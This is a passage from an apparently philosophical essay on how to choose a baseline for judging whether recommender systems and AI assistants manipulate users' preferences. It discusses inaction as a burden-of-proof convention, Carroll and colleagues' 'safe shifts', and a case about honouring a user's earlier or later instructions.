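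Another possibility is to ask people directly. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. A user's answer gives the company a target that she chose herself. But she chose it after years of using such platforms, and the company has an interest in how it words the question.

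### A baseline by convention

A defender of the inaction baseline could accept all this and reply that a baseline can be a convention about who has to justify what, even if it isn't free of influence. Untreated patients change as their illness takes its course, but a regulator can still reasonably require a new drug to do better than no treatment. A regulator could likewise require a company to show that its assistant leaves people better off than they would be without it.

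This defence is a reconstruction, but it fits much of the formal work. Carroll and colleagues say that the "participation constraint" in game theory inspired their test. Under such a constraint, nobody should do worse by joining a deal than by staying out. Staying out may be unpleasant, perhaps because of other people's earlier decisions, but each person can still fall back on it if the offer is bad. Farquhar and colleagues likewise prefer a baseline policy that is trustworthy, which is a different requirement from having no effect.

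Carroll and colleagues, who used a random recommender as their baseline in a 2022 paper, come closest to treating departures from a baseline as a reason to investigate. They define "safe shifts" as changes in preferences that they trust not to be particularly problematic, and they want someone to look into any recommender that causes very different changes. Flagging a harmless system is acceptable if the flag leads to an investigation, but not if it leads straight to a ban.

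Carolyn has to put the school's food somewhere, but a company doesn't have to release a chatbot. So it is fair to ask the company to justify releasing one, even though something else would have influenced people's choices without it. Once someone has asked the chatbot a question, the company is more like Carolyn, because it has to choose some response, even if that response is silence. In a dispute about a particular answer, it would usually be more useful to compare that answer with another the chatbot could have given.

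Even as a convention, inaction can favour one version of a person by accident. If Alice tells her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food and later asks for some, doing nothing carries out her earlier wish. If she had instead told it to order vegetables every Monday and later asked it to stop, doing nothing would carry out her later wish. The convention would put the burden of proof on the later Alice in the first case and on the earlier Alice in the second, only because one instruction was to refuse something and the other was to buy something. A rule that took her instructions into account would have to specify which Alice's instructions count.
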